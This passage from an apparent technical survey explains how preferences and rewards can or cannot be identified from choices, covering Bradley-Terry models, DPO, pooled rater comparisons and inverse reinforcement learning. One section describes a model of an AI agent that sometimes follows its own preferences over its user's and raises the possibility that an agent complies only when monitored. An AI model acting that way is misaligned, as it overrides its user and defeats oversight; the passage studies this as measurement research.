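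A perfect fit also does not confirm the assumption about errors. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly whenever the preferred and rejected responses come from two independent sources. Suppose a developer labels a strong model's answers as preferred and a weak model's answers as rejected. The strong model writes X 60 percent of the time and Y 40 percent, and the weak one writes X 20 percent and Y 80 percent. Leaving out pairs with identical answers, X beats Y six times out of seven, which gives a reward gap of ln 6, or about 1.8. This gap measures how often the two models write each answer, since nobody judged X against Y.

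*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a more worrying case, in which raters habitually prefer short answers or familiar formats. Their choices can also fit the model perfectly, and the fitted reward then includes the habit.

### The unit and the prompt constants

Even if we accept the logit model and have unlimited comparisons, we cannot separate the unit of utility from the amount of noise, because doubling every utility and every error leaves all choices the same. Researchers usually fix the amount of noise by convention.

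Language models are an unusually clear example because their noise is known. A language model computes a score for each possible next token (a word or part of one), and a sampling rule then picks one at random. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this is exactly McFadden's model, with the size of the errors set by a parameter called temperature. Between two tokens whose scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is chosen 73 percent of the time at temperature 1, 88 percent at temperature 0.5 and 62 percent at temperature 2. Someone who saw only the choices could not tell a halved temperature from doubled scores. As the temperature approaches zero, only the order of the scores matters.

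Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly in models with public weights, but the strengths of preference were not very stable. Adding a clearly inferior third asset to a menu of investments could change the gap between the other two, contrary to Luce's rule, though the order of the assets was more stable.

If people only compare answers to the same prompt, their choices also don't change when a constant is added to all the scores for one prompt, and this constant can differ between prompts. Suppose two answers to a cooking question score 3 and 2, and two answers to a medical question score 1 and 0. Adding 4 to both medical scores gives 5 and 4, and the higher-scoring answer to each question still has a predicted win rate of 73 percent. The network assigns scores to all four answers, but the comparisons don't determine whether the medical answers should score higher or lower than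 the cooking answers.

Whether this matters depends on what the developer does with the reward:

| Use | Depends on the prompt constants | Depends on the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several answers to one prompt | no | no |
| Deciding which of two models has the higher average reward on the same prompts | no | no |
| Training with a fixed penalty for changing the model | no | yes |
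| Adding the scores of two reward models | no | yes |
| Finding the prompts that a model answers worst | yes | no |
| Blocking every answer below a fixed score | yes | yes |

For example, a filter that blocks scores below 1.5 would block both medical answers with the original scores but neither after the shift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends a separate calibration step before using such scores as a safety filter.

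Only the first use in the table remains safe if the assumed error distribution is wrong, as long as the fitted rewards are still in the right order. Sun and colleagues argue that a developer who needs only the right order doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model and can instead train an ordinary classifier to predict which responses win.

Comparing answers across prompts can reduce the prompt constants to one. Someone who judges a cooking answer against a medical answer links the constants for those two prompts, and enough such links leave a single constant for the whole dataset. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt. But raters would need a clear idea of what it means for a cooking answer to be better than a medical one.

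Another solution measures every response against a reference answer to the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the reward with the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference answer. For harmlessness, they use refusals such as "I can't answer that" as references. Any constant added to the reward cancels, and the new score depends on a win rate that people could check.

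Using the logarithms of win rates also helps when developers combine several goals. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one response beats the reference 90 percent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45 percent of the time on one and 99 percent on the other. With logistic errors, each response's two rewards add up to 4.39, so the responses tie. With normal errors, the first would score higher, 2.56 to 2.20. Adding the logarithms instead is equivalent to multiplying the win rates, which gives 0.81 against 0.45 under either distribution. Wang and colleagues interpret this product as the chance that a response is good in both respects, which requires the two judgments to be independent.

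### Direct preference optimization

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, so that training doesn't exploit flaws in the learned reward. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives response y to prompt x with probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy stays the same.

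Rafael Rafailov and colleagues turned this formula around in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = λ ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers can therefore fit the policy to the comparisons without first training a reward model, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO).

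We can still read a reward from the policy by dropping the last term, but that sets the prompt constants by convention. Rawat illustrates this with an engine that its owner can keep or replace. Keeping it earns 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and replacing it earns −0.5 at either. Under the rewards implied by the policy, keeping it earns 0.24 at low mileage and 0.30 at high mileage. The gap between keeping and replacing is still 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage, but anyone who compared the implied rewards across mileages would wrongly conclude that keeping the engine earns more at high mileage than at low.

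DPO also relies on the assumption about errors. The policy depends on the size of each gap, and logistic and normal errors imply different gaps for strong preferences, so the choice between them affects how often the trained model gives each response. If people always prefer A to B, no finite gap fits perfectly, and training pushes the probability of B towards zero however large the penalty is.

### Assuming less about errors

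In 1975, Charles Manski proposed the maximum score method, which avoids choosing an error distribution. It assumes only that the better option is chosen more than half the time, so errors can be large in some comparisons and small in others. The method picks the utility function that agrees with the most choices.

Suppose a fast train saves 10 minutes. Most commuters take it when it costs 2 more than the slow train, but most don't when it costs 4 more. If utility falls by one for each minute and by w for each unit of money, w must be between 2.5 and 5. Observing choices at more fares would narrow this range toward the value of w implied by the fare at which commuters split evenly. It makes no difference whether 60 or 90 percent took the fast train at the lower fare, because the scale comes from the formula for utility.

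Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, discusses the drawbacks of this caution. The error of the maximum score estimate shrinks with the cube root of the number of choices, so halving it takes eight times as many choices instead of the usual four. Reward models also have no simple formula like the one for the commuters to supply a scale, so the method can recover at most which answer to each prompt is better.

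An intermediate approach from economics, the single-index model, assumes that win rates depend on utility gaps through the same increasing link function for every comparison, but leaves the function's shape unknown. Equal win rates then imply equal gaps. In the example with two 73 percent win rates, B's utility is halfway between A's and C's whether errors are logistic, normal or something else. Other options can mark off further equal steps, just as lunches did for breakfasts. With enough variety in the options, these steps determine both utility, up to a positive affine transformation, and the shape of the link function.

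Most of the scale therefore comes from assuming that all comparisons share the same link function, an assumption the logistic and normal models also make. It fails if raters are more careful about medicine than about jokes, because a 73 percent win rate then represents a different utility gap in each subject.

Kallus applies this approach to training language models, where the goal is the policy with the highest reward within a fixed distance of the reference model. If the network can represent that policy, the comparisons follow a single-index model. The prompt constants cancel and the unknown link absorbs the unit of reward, but the fixed distance still determines how far the policy should move. Recovering the policy without knowing the link requires varied gaps between responses and at least three possible responses per prompt, because two responses have only one gap between them, which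 is not enough to build a scale in steps.

Kallus proposes three training methods. One alternates between fitting a nondecreasing link and improving the policy. Another estimates the link by averaging the results of comparisons with similar gaps. The third uses the ranking of gaps across comparisons and doesn't estimate the link.

Kallus tested them on simulated preferences, using links that ranged from logistic to one where the better option wins only 56 percent of the time at a gap of 1 but 94 percent of the time at a gap of 2. Under a logit model, those percentages would imply that the second gap is more than 11 times the first. With 1,000 comparisons per run, all the methods did well under the logistic link, and DPO got worse as the link moved away from it. The ranking method also got worse, because its practical version still used a logistic formula in its training objective. The averaging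 method did best throughout.

In a small test with a language model, Kallus generated two responses to each of 5,000 prompts and simulated preferences from another model's scores. DPO again did worse as the link became less logistic, and the three new methods were less affected. This time the ranking method gave the most stable results of the three. Kallus advises treating the test as qualitative because it had only four repetitions.

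The new methods are harder to train than DPO, and their theoretical guarantees assume exact optimisation, which neural network training does not achieve. The averaging method also cannot distinguish a reward from its negative, so it needs a final check that the policy favours the responses people preferred. Both experiments used the same link for every comparison, so they do not show how the methods would perform with raters who are more careful on some subjects than others.

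## Pooled choices: what comparisons from many people hide

Suppose 70 percent of a café's customers on any given day buy coffee and the rest buy tea. Every customer might pick coffee 70 percent of the time, or 70 percent of customers might always pick coffee and the others never do. The daily totals fit both descriptions. Economists describe both cases with random utility models, in which each choice comes from a ranking drawn at random. Lin (2026) explains in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* that the draw can represent one person's changing preferences or differences between people.

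We ask whether pooled choices reveal how many people hold each ranking. To isolate the effect of pooling, we first assume that each person has a fixed ranking and makes no mistakes.

### What pairs leave out

In one population, half the people rank three options ABC, from best to worst, and the other half rank them CBA. In another, half rank them BAC and half rank them CAB.

| Options offered | Half ABC, half CBA | Half BAC, half CAB |
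|---|---|---|
| A or B | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| A or C | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| B or C | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| A, B or C | half A, half C | half B, half C |

Everyone in the first population ranks B second of the three options, while in the second population half the people rank it first and half rank it last. Someone looking for a compromise would want to know about this difference, but pairwise comparisons cannot reveal it. Choices from all three options do, because nobody in the first population picks B.

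With three options, choices from every menu always reveal the share of people with each ranking. For example, the share with the ranking ABC is the share who choose B over C minus the share who choose B from all three. The people who remain like B more than C but like A even more. This gives 50 percent for the first population and 0 for the second. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, credits the general result to Henry Block and Jacob Marschak.

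### Four options can defeat every menu

*Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2024) illustrates the problem with an apple (a), a banana (b), cherries (c) and a dragonfruit (d). Suppose half of one population ranks them abcd and the other half badc. In a second population, half rank them abdc and the other half bacd.

Everyone prefers the apple and the banana to the other two fruits. If a menu has both, half the people take the apple and half take the banana. If it has only one of them, everyone takes that one. If it has only the cherries and the dragonfruit, half take each. This is true of both populations, so we can't tell them apart by their choices from any menu. This example of non-uniqueness comes from Peter Fishburn (1998), and Salvador Barberà and Prasanta Pattanaik had found another in 1986.

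Suppose a grocer wants to send every apple buyer a coupon for either cherries or dragonfruit. Apple buyers prefer cherries in the first population and dragonfruit in the second. The pooled choices show how many people prefer apples to bananas and how many prefer cherries to dragonfruit, but not whether the people who prefer apples are the ones who prefer cherries. The grocer could tell which coupon to send if a loyalty card linked each customer's two choices.

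Without such links, we can still put bounds on the overlap. If 70 percent of people prefer apples to bananas and 60 percent prefer cherries to dragonfruit, between 30 and 60 percent must have both preferences. *Attention Overload* (2021) describes how to get the tightest bounds in general: find the smallest and largest share among all populations that fit the choices.

Caradonna and Turansick also show how to construct every population that fits the choice shares. If two groups of equal size have the same top few options, but order those options differently and order the rest differently, they can exchange the bottom parts of their rankings without changing any choice share. Any two populations with identical choice shares differ only by a series of such exchanges.

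The logit model's random errors give every possible ranking some positive probability, so with four or more options there are always groups that could exchange the bottoms of their rankings. Turansick concludes that choices which fit the logit model perfectly also fit other distributions of rankings. The logit utilities are unique up to a constant only because we assume the logit form.

### What economists add to recover the spread of tastes

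Pooled choices provide too little information to determine what share of people hold each possible ranking. With four options there are 24 possible rankings, but all the menus together provide only 17 independent choice shares. For the choices always to determine the share of people with each ranking, we would have to limit the possible rankings in advance to at most 18. With ten options, the limit is 4,098 out of about 3.6 million rankings. Chambers and Turansick (2024) prove that the fraction of rankings we can allow rapidly approaches zero as the number of options grows.

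One way to restrict the rankings is to assume that the options have a natural order. Jose Apesteguia and colleagues (2017) assume that we can line people up so that, as we move along the line, preferences shift only towards options later in this order. Suppose we order the fruits from familiar to exotic as a, b, c, d. Going from abcd to badc shifts both comparisons towards the more exotic fruit, so the first population is allowed. Going from abdc to bacd shifts one comparison towards the more exotic fruit and the other towards the more familiar one, so the second is ruled out. But if we had called cherries more exotic than dragonfruit, we would have inferred the second population from the same choices.

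Product characteristics can provide the missing information with less reliance on such judgments. Suppose half of one group of train passengers would pay 10 for a faster train and another 10 for a quiet carriage, while the rest would pay for neither. In a second group, half would pay 10 for speed only and the other half would pay 10 for quiet only. If we sell either feature alone for 6, half the passengers in each group buy it. If we sell both features together for 15, half of the first group buys and nobody in the second group does.

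Varying the amounts of speed and quiet as well as the price would reveal how the value of every combination is distributed across people. By the Cramér-Wold theorem, these distributions together determine the joint distribution of the two tastes.

Economists usually study such choices with a mixed logit model, in which each person has their own weights on the characteristics and also makes logit errors. Jeremy Fox and three co-authors proved in 2012 that enough variation in characteristics identifies the distribution of these weights. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) adds that some features of this distribution, such as the share of people whose weight is below a given level, are identified only irregularly, meaning that estimates of them improve more slowly than usual as data accumulate. The 2012 proof assumes logit errors. *Nonparametric Identification of Random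 Coefficients in Endogenous and Heterogeneous Aggregate Demand Models* (2022) avoids that assumption in a related model of market-level data.

Gambles work similarly. Suppose everyone maximises expected utility, and each person chooses between the middle of three prizes and a gamble between the best and the worst. If 20 percent of people gamble when the chance of the best prize is 40 percent, and 70 percent gamble when it is 60 percent, then half of all the people have a utility for the middle prize between 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale from 0 for the worst prize to 1 for the best. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choices among lotteries identify the whole distribution of such preferences, however many prizes there are.

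People often violate expected utility, so Lin examines whether the distribution is still unique under more general models. It is unique if people give extra weight to disappointing outcomes. If the model instead gives each prize its own weight in the average, which is also a mild generalisation, the distribution is unique with three prizes but not with four or more. So even a simple model close to expected utility can be unidentified.

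Learning from shopping data also requires extra assumptions when no single utility function fits all the shoppers. Birge, Li and Sun (2022), in *Learning from Stochastically Revealed Preference*, assume that utilities are linear and cluster around an average, with one number for the spread. Their method can recover both, but only if prices and budgets vary enough for different averages and spreads to predict different purchases.

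### One reward for many raters

In RLHF, developers usually pool comparisons from many raters and fit a single Bradley-Terry reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count if each pair is compared equally often and the reward can take any value for each response. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above another candidate. For pooled comparisons, it amounts to the average share of comparisons that a response wins.

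The proof relies on the fact that training adjusts each response's reward until the response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A response with a higher reward always has more predicted wins, so the rewards must follow the order of actual wins.

The example below uses numbers from Siththaranjan and colleagues. Three groups of raters compare three answers to a technical question, and each rater always picks the answer with the higher utility.

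| | Computer program | Plain explanation | Vague remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Share of comparisons won | 60% | 65% | 25% |

The program has the highest average utility, and 60 percent of raters prefer it to each of the other answers. But the explanation beats the vague remark so often that it wins more comparisons in total and gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that the program will win only 46 percent of its comparisons with the explanation.

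The program would have come first if the developer had left out the vague remark, or if the largest group had lied and said they preferred the vague remark to the explanation. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

A different voting rule could put the program first, but no rule could reliably find the answer with the highest average utility. Suppose the program were worth 3.5 to the largest group instead of 10. Every comparison would turn out the same, but the program's average utility would be 2.1, lower than the explanation's. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always rank responses by average utility, even if we assume that utility can be compared between people.

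They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention it less, even though the information matters far more to the students who need it. But giving strong preferences less weight can also protect the majority from a small group with extreme views.

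The Borda ranking matches average utility if the differences between raters are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response, and if that distribution meets a mild condition. These assumptions are plausible when the differences come from careless mistakes, but much less plausible in the Pell Grant case, where opinions vary more about one response than about another.

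If raters make errors, their error rates carry some information about strength of preference, but pooling distorts that information. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models raters who each follow the Bradley-Terry model with their own rewards. Suppose half of them assign A a reward 4.6 higher than B, and the other half assign B a reward 1.0 higher than A. A wins 99 percent of comparisons in the first group and 27 percent in the second, or 63 percent overall. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled comparisons gives a reward gap of about 0.5 in favour of A, while the average gap across raters is 1.8.

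### Attempts to do better than a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a distribution of scores instead of a single reward. They tested this on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without giving the model labels to distinguish the two. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data so that the prompt would not reveal which criterion applied.

On prompts designed to get around safety training, an ordinary reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one 25 percent of the time. A version that used the low end of each response's score distribution did so 13 percent of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

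This shows that the estimated spread can be useful, but it doesn't solve the identification problem. The method assumes that scores for different responses are independent and have a particular form. It would give the same answer for the ABC and CBA population as for the BAC and CAB population, because their pairwise comparisons are identical, even though B is the worst option for half the people in the second population and for no one in the first.

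Other researchers have changed the voting rule while keeping the comparisons. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a rule that can choose randomly among responses, but if one response, such as the program, beats every other head to head, the rule always picks it. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found a way to reweight the Bradley-Terry loss so that the resulting ranking agrees with majority preferences between pairs.

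*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead aims to represent groups of raters in proportion to their size. Pairwise comparisons limit how well any method can do this. In the first population described at the start of this section, half the people like A best, while in the second nobody does.

Richer feedback would help more. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) argue that learning about unobserved differences between raters requires comparisons of three responses. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that when raters must choose between two responses, an even split can mean either that they disagree or that they are indifferent. Letting them declare a tie would help to distinguish these cases.

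Some training methods also allow for differences in how strongly people respond to a gap in reward. MixDPO, introduced by Imai and colleagues in 2026, averages over an estimated distribution of these sensitivities, much as a mixed logit averages over tastes. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) warns against treating a fitted scale of this general kind as a measure of rater error, since disagreement can also come from unclear tasks or legitimate differences in preference.

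### An agent that follows its user some of the time

Pooled choices can also come from a single AI agent. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, considers an agent that chooses on behalf of a user but sometimes follows preferences of its own. In his Luce Alignment Model, the agent chooses x from menu S with probability

α · u(x)/u(S) + (1 − α) · v(x)/v(S),

where u gives the user's strengths of preference, v gives the agent's own, and u(S) and v(S) are their totals over the menu. Suleymanov calls α compliance, the probability that the agent follows the user. Alignment is the similarity between u and v. An agent with the same preferences as its user makes the same choices whatever its compliance.

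Under Luce's rule, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the menu, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A mixture of two Luce rules usually violates it. Suppose half of all commuters always drive and half always take a bus. If the only bus is red, the odds of car against red bus are 1 to 1. If we add a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the bus riders split evenly between the two and those odds become 2 to 1.

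In one of Suleymanov's examples, the user's strengths for x, y and z are in the ratio 3:2:1, the agent's own are 1:2:3, and α is 1/2. The choice probabilities are:

| | x or y | x, y or z |
|---|---|---|
| User | 3/5, 2/5 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 |
| Agent's own preferences | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Agent's actual choices | 7/15, 8/15 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Adding z changes the agent's odds of choosing x over y from 7:8 to 1:1. When the agent follows its own preferences, it often switches to z, so a larger share of its remaining choices of x or y follow the preferences of the user, who prefers x.

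If we can observe the choices of both the user and the agent, the size of this change reveals α. For two sets of choice probabilities p and q, let

D(p, q) = p(x, S) q(y, T) − p(y, S) q(x, T),

where S is the larger menu and T the smaller one. This is zero if the odds under p in S equal the odds under q in T, so D(p, p) is zero for anyone who satisfies IIA. Let M be the agent's actual choices, U the user's choices and O the choices the agent would make on its own. If we write K for D(U, O) + D(O, U), then

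- D(M, M) = α(1 − α)K, and
- D(M, U) + D(U, M) = (1 − α)K.

Dividing the first by the second gives α, which here is (1/45)/(2/45) = 1/2. We then subtract half of the user's probabilities from the agent's actual ones and double the result to get the second row of the table, from which we can read v. This method fails if the agent's choices are identical to the user's, because the agent might be fully compliant or might share the user's preferences, and the difference matters if compliance later falls.

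Swapping u with v and α with 1 − α leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the agent's choices alone cannot distinguish the two cases, however many we observe. Suleymanov proves that with at least four options, we can almost always recover the two utilities and their weights, but not which utility belongs to the user.

In his example, u is (1, 2, 4, 5), v is (1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2) and α is 3/4. If we fix the first option's utility at 1, the choice probabilities give a cubic equation for the second option's utility, with solutions 2, 0.8 and about 1.34. Two of these must be the true values. Each pair of solutions implies a value for α, and only the correct pairs imply the same value for every option, either 3/4 or 1/4. We learn that the user and the agent have opposite rankings, but not whether the agent follows the user 75 or 25 percent of the time. Assuming that α is above one half would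 settle this.

The result is consistent with Turansick's finding that other distributions of rankings can always reproduce logit choices over four options, because Suleymanov allows only mixtures of two Luce rules. This assumption may be wrong for real agents, and an analyst who used the model could then mistake a context effect, like the one Buchanan and Foster found with an inferior asset, for a second set of preferences. With both parties' choices, the analyst can test for this, since every menu from which α can be calculated must give the same value.

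Suleymanov also suggests comparing compliance in the laboratory with compliance in ordinary use, because an agent might follow its user only when it is being monitored. If the same user took part and wanted the same things in both settings, the laboratory data would also show which of the two utilities recovered from ordinary use is the user's.

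## Repeated decisions over time: replacing bus engines and inverse reinforcement learning

In most of the examples so far, a choice did not affect what the person could choose next. But when a maintenance manager keeps an old bus engine for another month, he will have an even older engine to decide about next month. His choice depends on this month's costs and the costs he expects later, and a researcher who sees only the choice has to work out how much each contributed.

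### Harold Zurcher's engines

In a 1987 *Econometrica* article, John Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Rust had about ten years of monthly records of each bus's mileage and engine replacements. Each month Zurcher could keep an engine, which became more expensive to run as its mileage rose, or pay to replace it and start again from zero mileage.

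Rust assumed that Zurcher minimised expected discounted costs. He estimated from the records how fast mileage builds up, and assumed that Zurcher expected the same. For each replacement cost and formula he tried for how running costs rise with mileage, he solved Zurcher's planning problem to find how often a manager with those costs would replace an engine at each mileage. He then chose the costs that made the actual record most likely.

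A manager who looked only at mileage would replace every engine at the same point, which Zurcher did not do. Rust therefore added a shock to the reward of each option, which Zurcher could see and Rust could not. It might stand for a mechanic's report, for example. If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, as in the static logit model, the probability of choosing action a in state s is

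P(a|s) = e^Q(s,a) / Σ_b e^Q(s,b),

where

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[V(S′)] and V(s) = ln Σ_b e^Q(s,b).

Here S′ is the next state, Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a now and choosing optimally afterwards, and V(s) is the value of being in state s before this month's shocks are known. The formula is the logit model with Q in place of utility, with Q measured in units where the shocks have scale 1.

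### Two explanations for the same probabilities

Brian Ziebart and colleagues reached the same formula in machine learning without any shocks. Many policies can match the averages in a set of demonstrations, such as the average distance that drivers cover on motorways. Their method, maximum-entropy IRL, picks the most random of these policies to avoid assuming any pattern beyond these averages. Equivalently, the agent maximises its return plus an entropy bonus, the sum of −p ln p over the probabilities p of its actions. Rawat and Rust report that an early version correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes in held-out data.

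Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that Rust's model and maximum-entropy IRL lead to identical equations for Q and for the choice probabilities. If keeping an engine has a Q of 2 and replacing it has a Q of 1, both models predict that the manager keeps it 73 percent of the time and give the state a value of ln(e² + e¹), or 2.31. The average Q of his choices is 1.73. In Rust's model, the remaining 0.58 of the state's value is the average shock of the option he picks, since he tends to pick an option when its shock is favourable. In maximum-entropy IRL, it is the entropy bonus.

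Records of states and actions cannot show which explanation is right. Rawat and Rust find the economic one more natural, because it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. For welfare, it matters more whether the randomness is worth anything to the manager. If the company ordered him always to keep the engine, he would lose 0.31 under either explanation. If his variation were error, as some other IRL methods assume, the same order would raise his average Q from 1.73 to 2.

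### Moving reward between states

Even if we know the discount rate, the transition probabilities and the distribution of the shocks, many rewards fit the same choices. To construct one, we choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential. We then add the discounted expected potential of the next state to each reward and subtract the potential of the current state:

R₂(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s).

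This is the potential shaping we met with lotteries over whole runs. To see why behaviour doesn't change, suppose the value of each state falls by its potential, so that V₂(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). The discounted future value of an action then falls by γE[Φ(S′)], which cancels the same term added to its reward, leaving Q₂(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the choice probabilities don't change. Putting Q₂ into the formula for V gives V(s) − Φ(s), as we supposed.

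Skalse and colleagues prove that such behaviour leaves only two ambiguities, potential shaping and changes that move reward among an action's possible next states without changing its average. Kang credits the corresponding result in economics to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002). The behaviour of the optimal expert who steered the cart put only an upper limit on the rewards of the actions he avoided. Here the choice frequencies determine how much worse each action is and leave one number per state free, so the class of compatible rewards is smaller.

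Suppose an engine is either new or worn, and the discount rate is 0.9. Keeping a new engine makes it worn by next month, keeping a worn engine leaves it worn, and replacing either gives a new one. We choose a potential of 0 for new and 10 for worn.

| State and action | Original reward | Altered reward | Change in reward | Change in discounted future value | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
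| New, keep | 5 | 14 | +9 | −9 | 0 |
| New, replace | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worn, keep | 1 | 0 | −1 | −9 | −10 |
| Worn, replace | −5 | −15 | −10 | 0 | −10 |

Within each state, altering the rewards changes the total value of both actions by the same amount, so the manager still replaces about 8 percent of worn engines each month and almost no new ones. But replacement costs the same in both states under the original rewards, while under the altered ones it costs three times as much for a worn engine as for a new one.

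Using the logarithms of the choice probabilities as rewards fits the choices equally well. The value of every state is then zero, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1 and ln 1 is 0. A manager with these rewards would have no reason to think about the future, yet he would behave exactly like one who plans carefully. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that this works for any probabilities above zero. So if the rewards are unrestricted, no pattern of choices in a single environment can contradict the model, whereas a shopper's purchases can violate GARP.

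### When the engines get better

Suppose the company switches to better engines, which stay new half the time when the manager keeps them. Applying the potentials in this environment would raise the reward for keeping a new engine by 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10) = 4.5. The altered reward is 9 higher than the original because we calculated it for engines that always became worn, so it overvalues keeping a new engine by 4.5.

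The manager can collect this excess repeatedly while the engine stays new, so he also has too strong a reason to replace worn engines. He would replace 42 percent of worn engines each month under the original rewards and 95 percent under the altered ones.

We can avoid this error by letting the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. The potential term is then γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the state that follows. Keeping a new engine earns an extra 9 if the engine becomes worn and nothing if it stays new. With the better engines, the average extra reward is 4.5, which again cancels the change in future value. This kind of potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged whatever the transition probabilities are.

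However, the old engines never stayed new, so the records contain no evidence about the reward for that outcome. The shaping formula gave it an extra reward of zero, but a reward of −20 would fit the old records just as well. A reward that depends on the next state therefore has the same problem as the icy road, where demonstrations revealed only an average over the dock and the ditch. Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action. When each action has only one possible result, as with the old engines, a reward restricted in this way can still be shaped by any potential.

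### Knowing the payoff of one action

With two states and two actions, the records give us two choice probabilities, but we need to find four rewards. Rust set out this problem in a 1994 handbook chapter. Magnac and Thesmar then showed that we can recover the other rewards if we know the reward of one action in every state, the discount rate, the transition probabilities and the distribution of the shocks. Economists often call the action with the known reward the anchor action.

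Suppose we know that replacement has a reward of −5 in both states. The formula for the choice probabilities implies that V(s) = Q(s, replace) − ln P(replace|s). The manager replaces new engines about 0.154 percent of the time, and −ln 0.00154 is about 6.47. Replacement leads to a new engine, so

V(new) = −5 + 0.9V(new) + 6.47,

which gives a value of about 14.7. For worn engines, the replacement probability is 7.8 percent, and the same method gives −5 + 0.9 × 14.7 + 2.55, or about 10.8. The log-odds of keeping against replacing then give the Q of keeping in each state. Subtracting the discounted future value leaves rewards of 5 for keeping a new engine and 1 for keeping a worn one.

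A researcher who wrongly assumed that replacing a worn engine had a reward of −15 would have recovered the altered rewards instead. Those rewards would have fitted the records perfectly, so the researcher would have had no warning that the prediction for the better engines was wrong. Rawat and Rust therefore call this type of assumption "far from innocuous". Kang calls it a normalization rather than a restriction because it does not limit the behaviour the model can fit. But it is not a proper normalization by the definition Gao uses, which requires that it add no information, because here it changes the prediction for the better engines.

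As long as the same actions remain available, an error in the anchor's reward affects predicted behaviour only if the error differs between states. For example, if we set the replacement reward to 0 in both states when it is really −5, every estimated reward is too high by 5. This is shaping with the same potential in every state, so it doesn't change behaviour.

Rust estimated Zurcher's replacement cost, although Kang gives engine replacement as an example of an anchor whose payoff the researcher specifies in advance. Rust could estimate the cost because he assumed it was the same at every mileage. In our example, this assumption rules out the altered rewards, under which replacement costs 5 for a new engine and 15 for a worn one.

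The problem is harder when no action has an obvious payoff. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) describes a result by Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki (2014) about firms that enter and leave a market. The firms' decisions do not separately identify the cost of entering, the fixed cost of operating and the scrap value on leaving. A common solution is to set the scrap value to zero, but this can change predictions about a new policy.

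### How much the manager cares about the future

Rust found that the records contained little information about Zurcher's discount rate, so he fixed it at 0.9999 per month. Rust's 1994 chapter and Magnac and Thesmar's article show more generally that choice probabilities alone cannot identify the discount rate if rewards are unrestricted. For example, the rewards made from log-probabilities give every state a value of zero, so they fit the same choices at any discount rate.

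Knowing the replacement reward does not solve this problem. The following rewards all fit the engine example, with a replacement reward of −5 in both states:

| Discount rate γ | Reward for keeping a new engine | Reward for keeping a worn engine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

If a manager replaces 8 percent of his worn engines and cares only about this month, he must dislike running them quite strongly, but if he looks ahead, he may replace a worn engine that still earns money because a new one will earn more.

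Outside knowledge about rewards can therefore narrow the range of discount rates. If we know that a worn engine earns more than zero each month, the discount rate must be above about 0.64, and if we know that it earns exactly 1, the rate must be 0.9.

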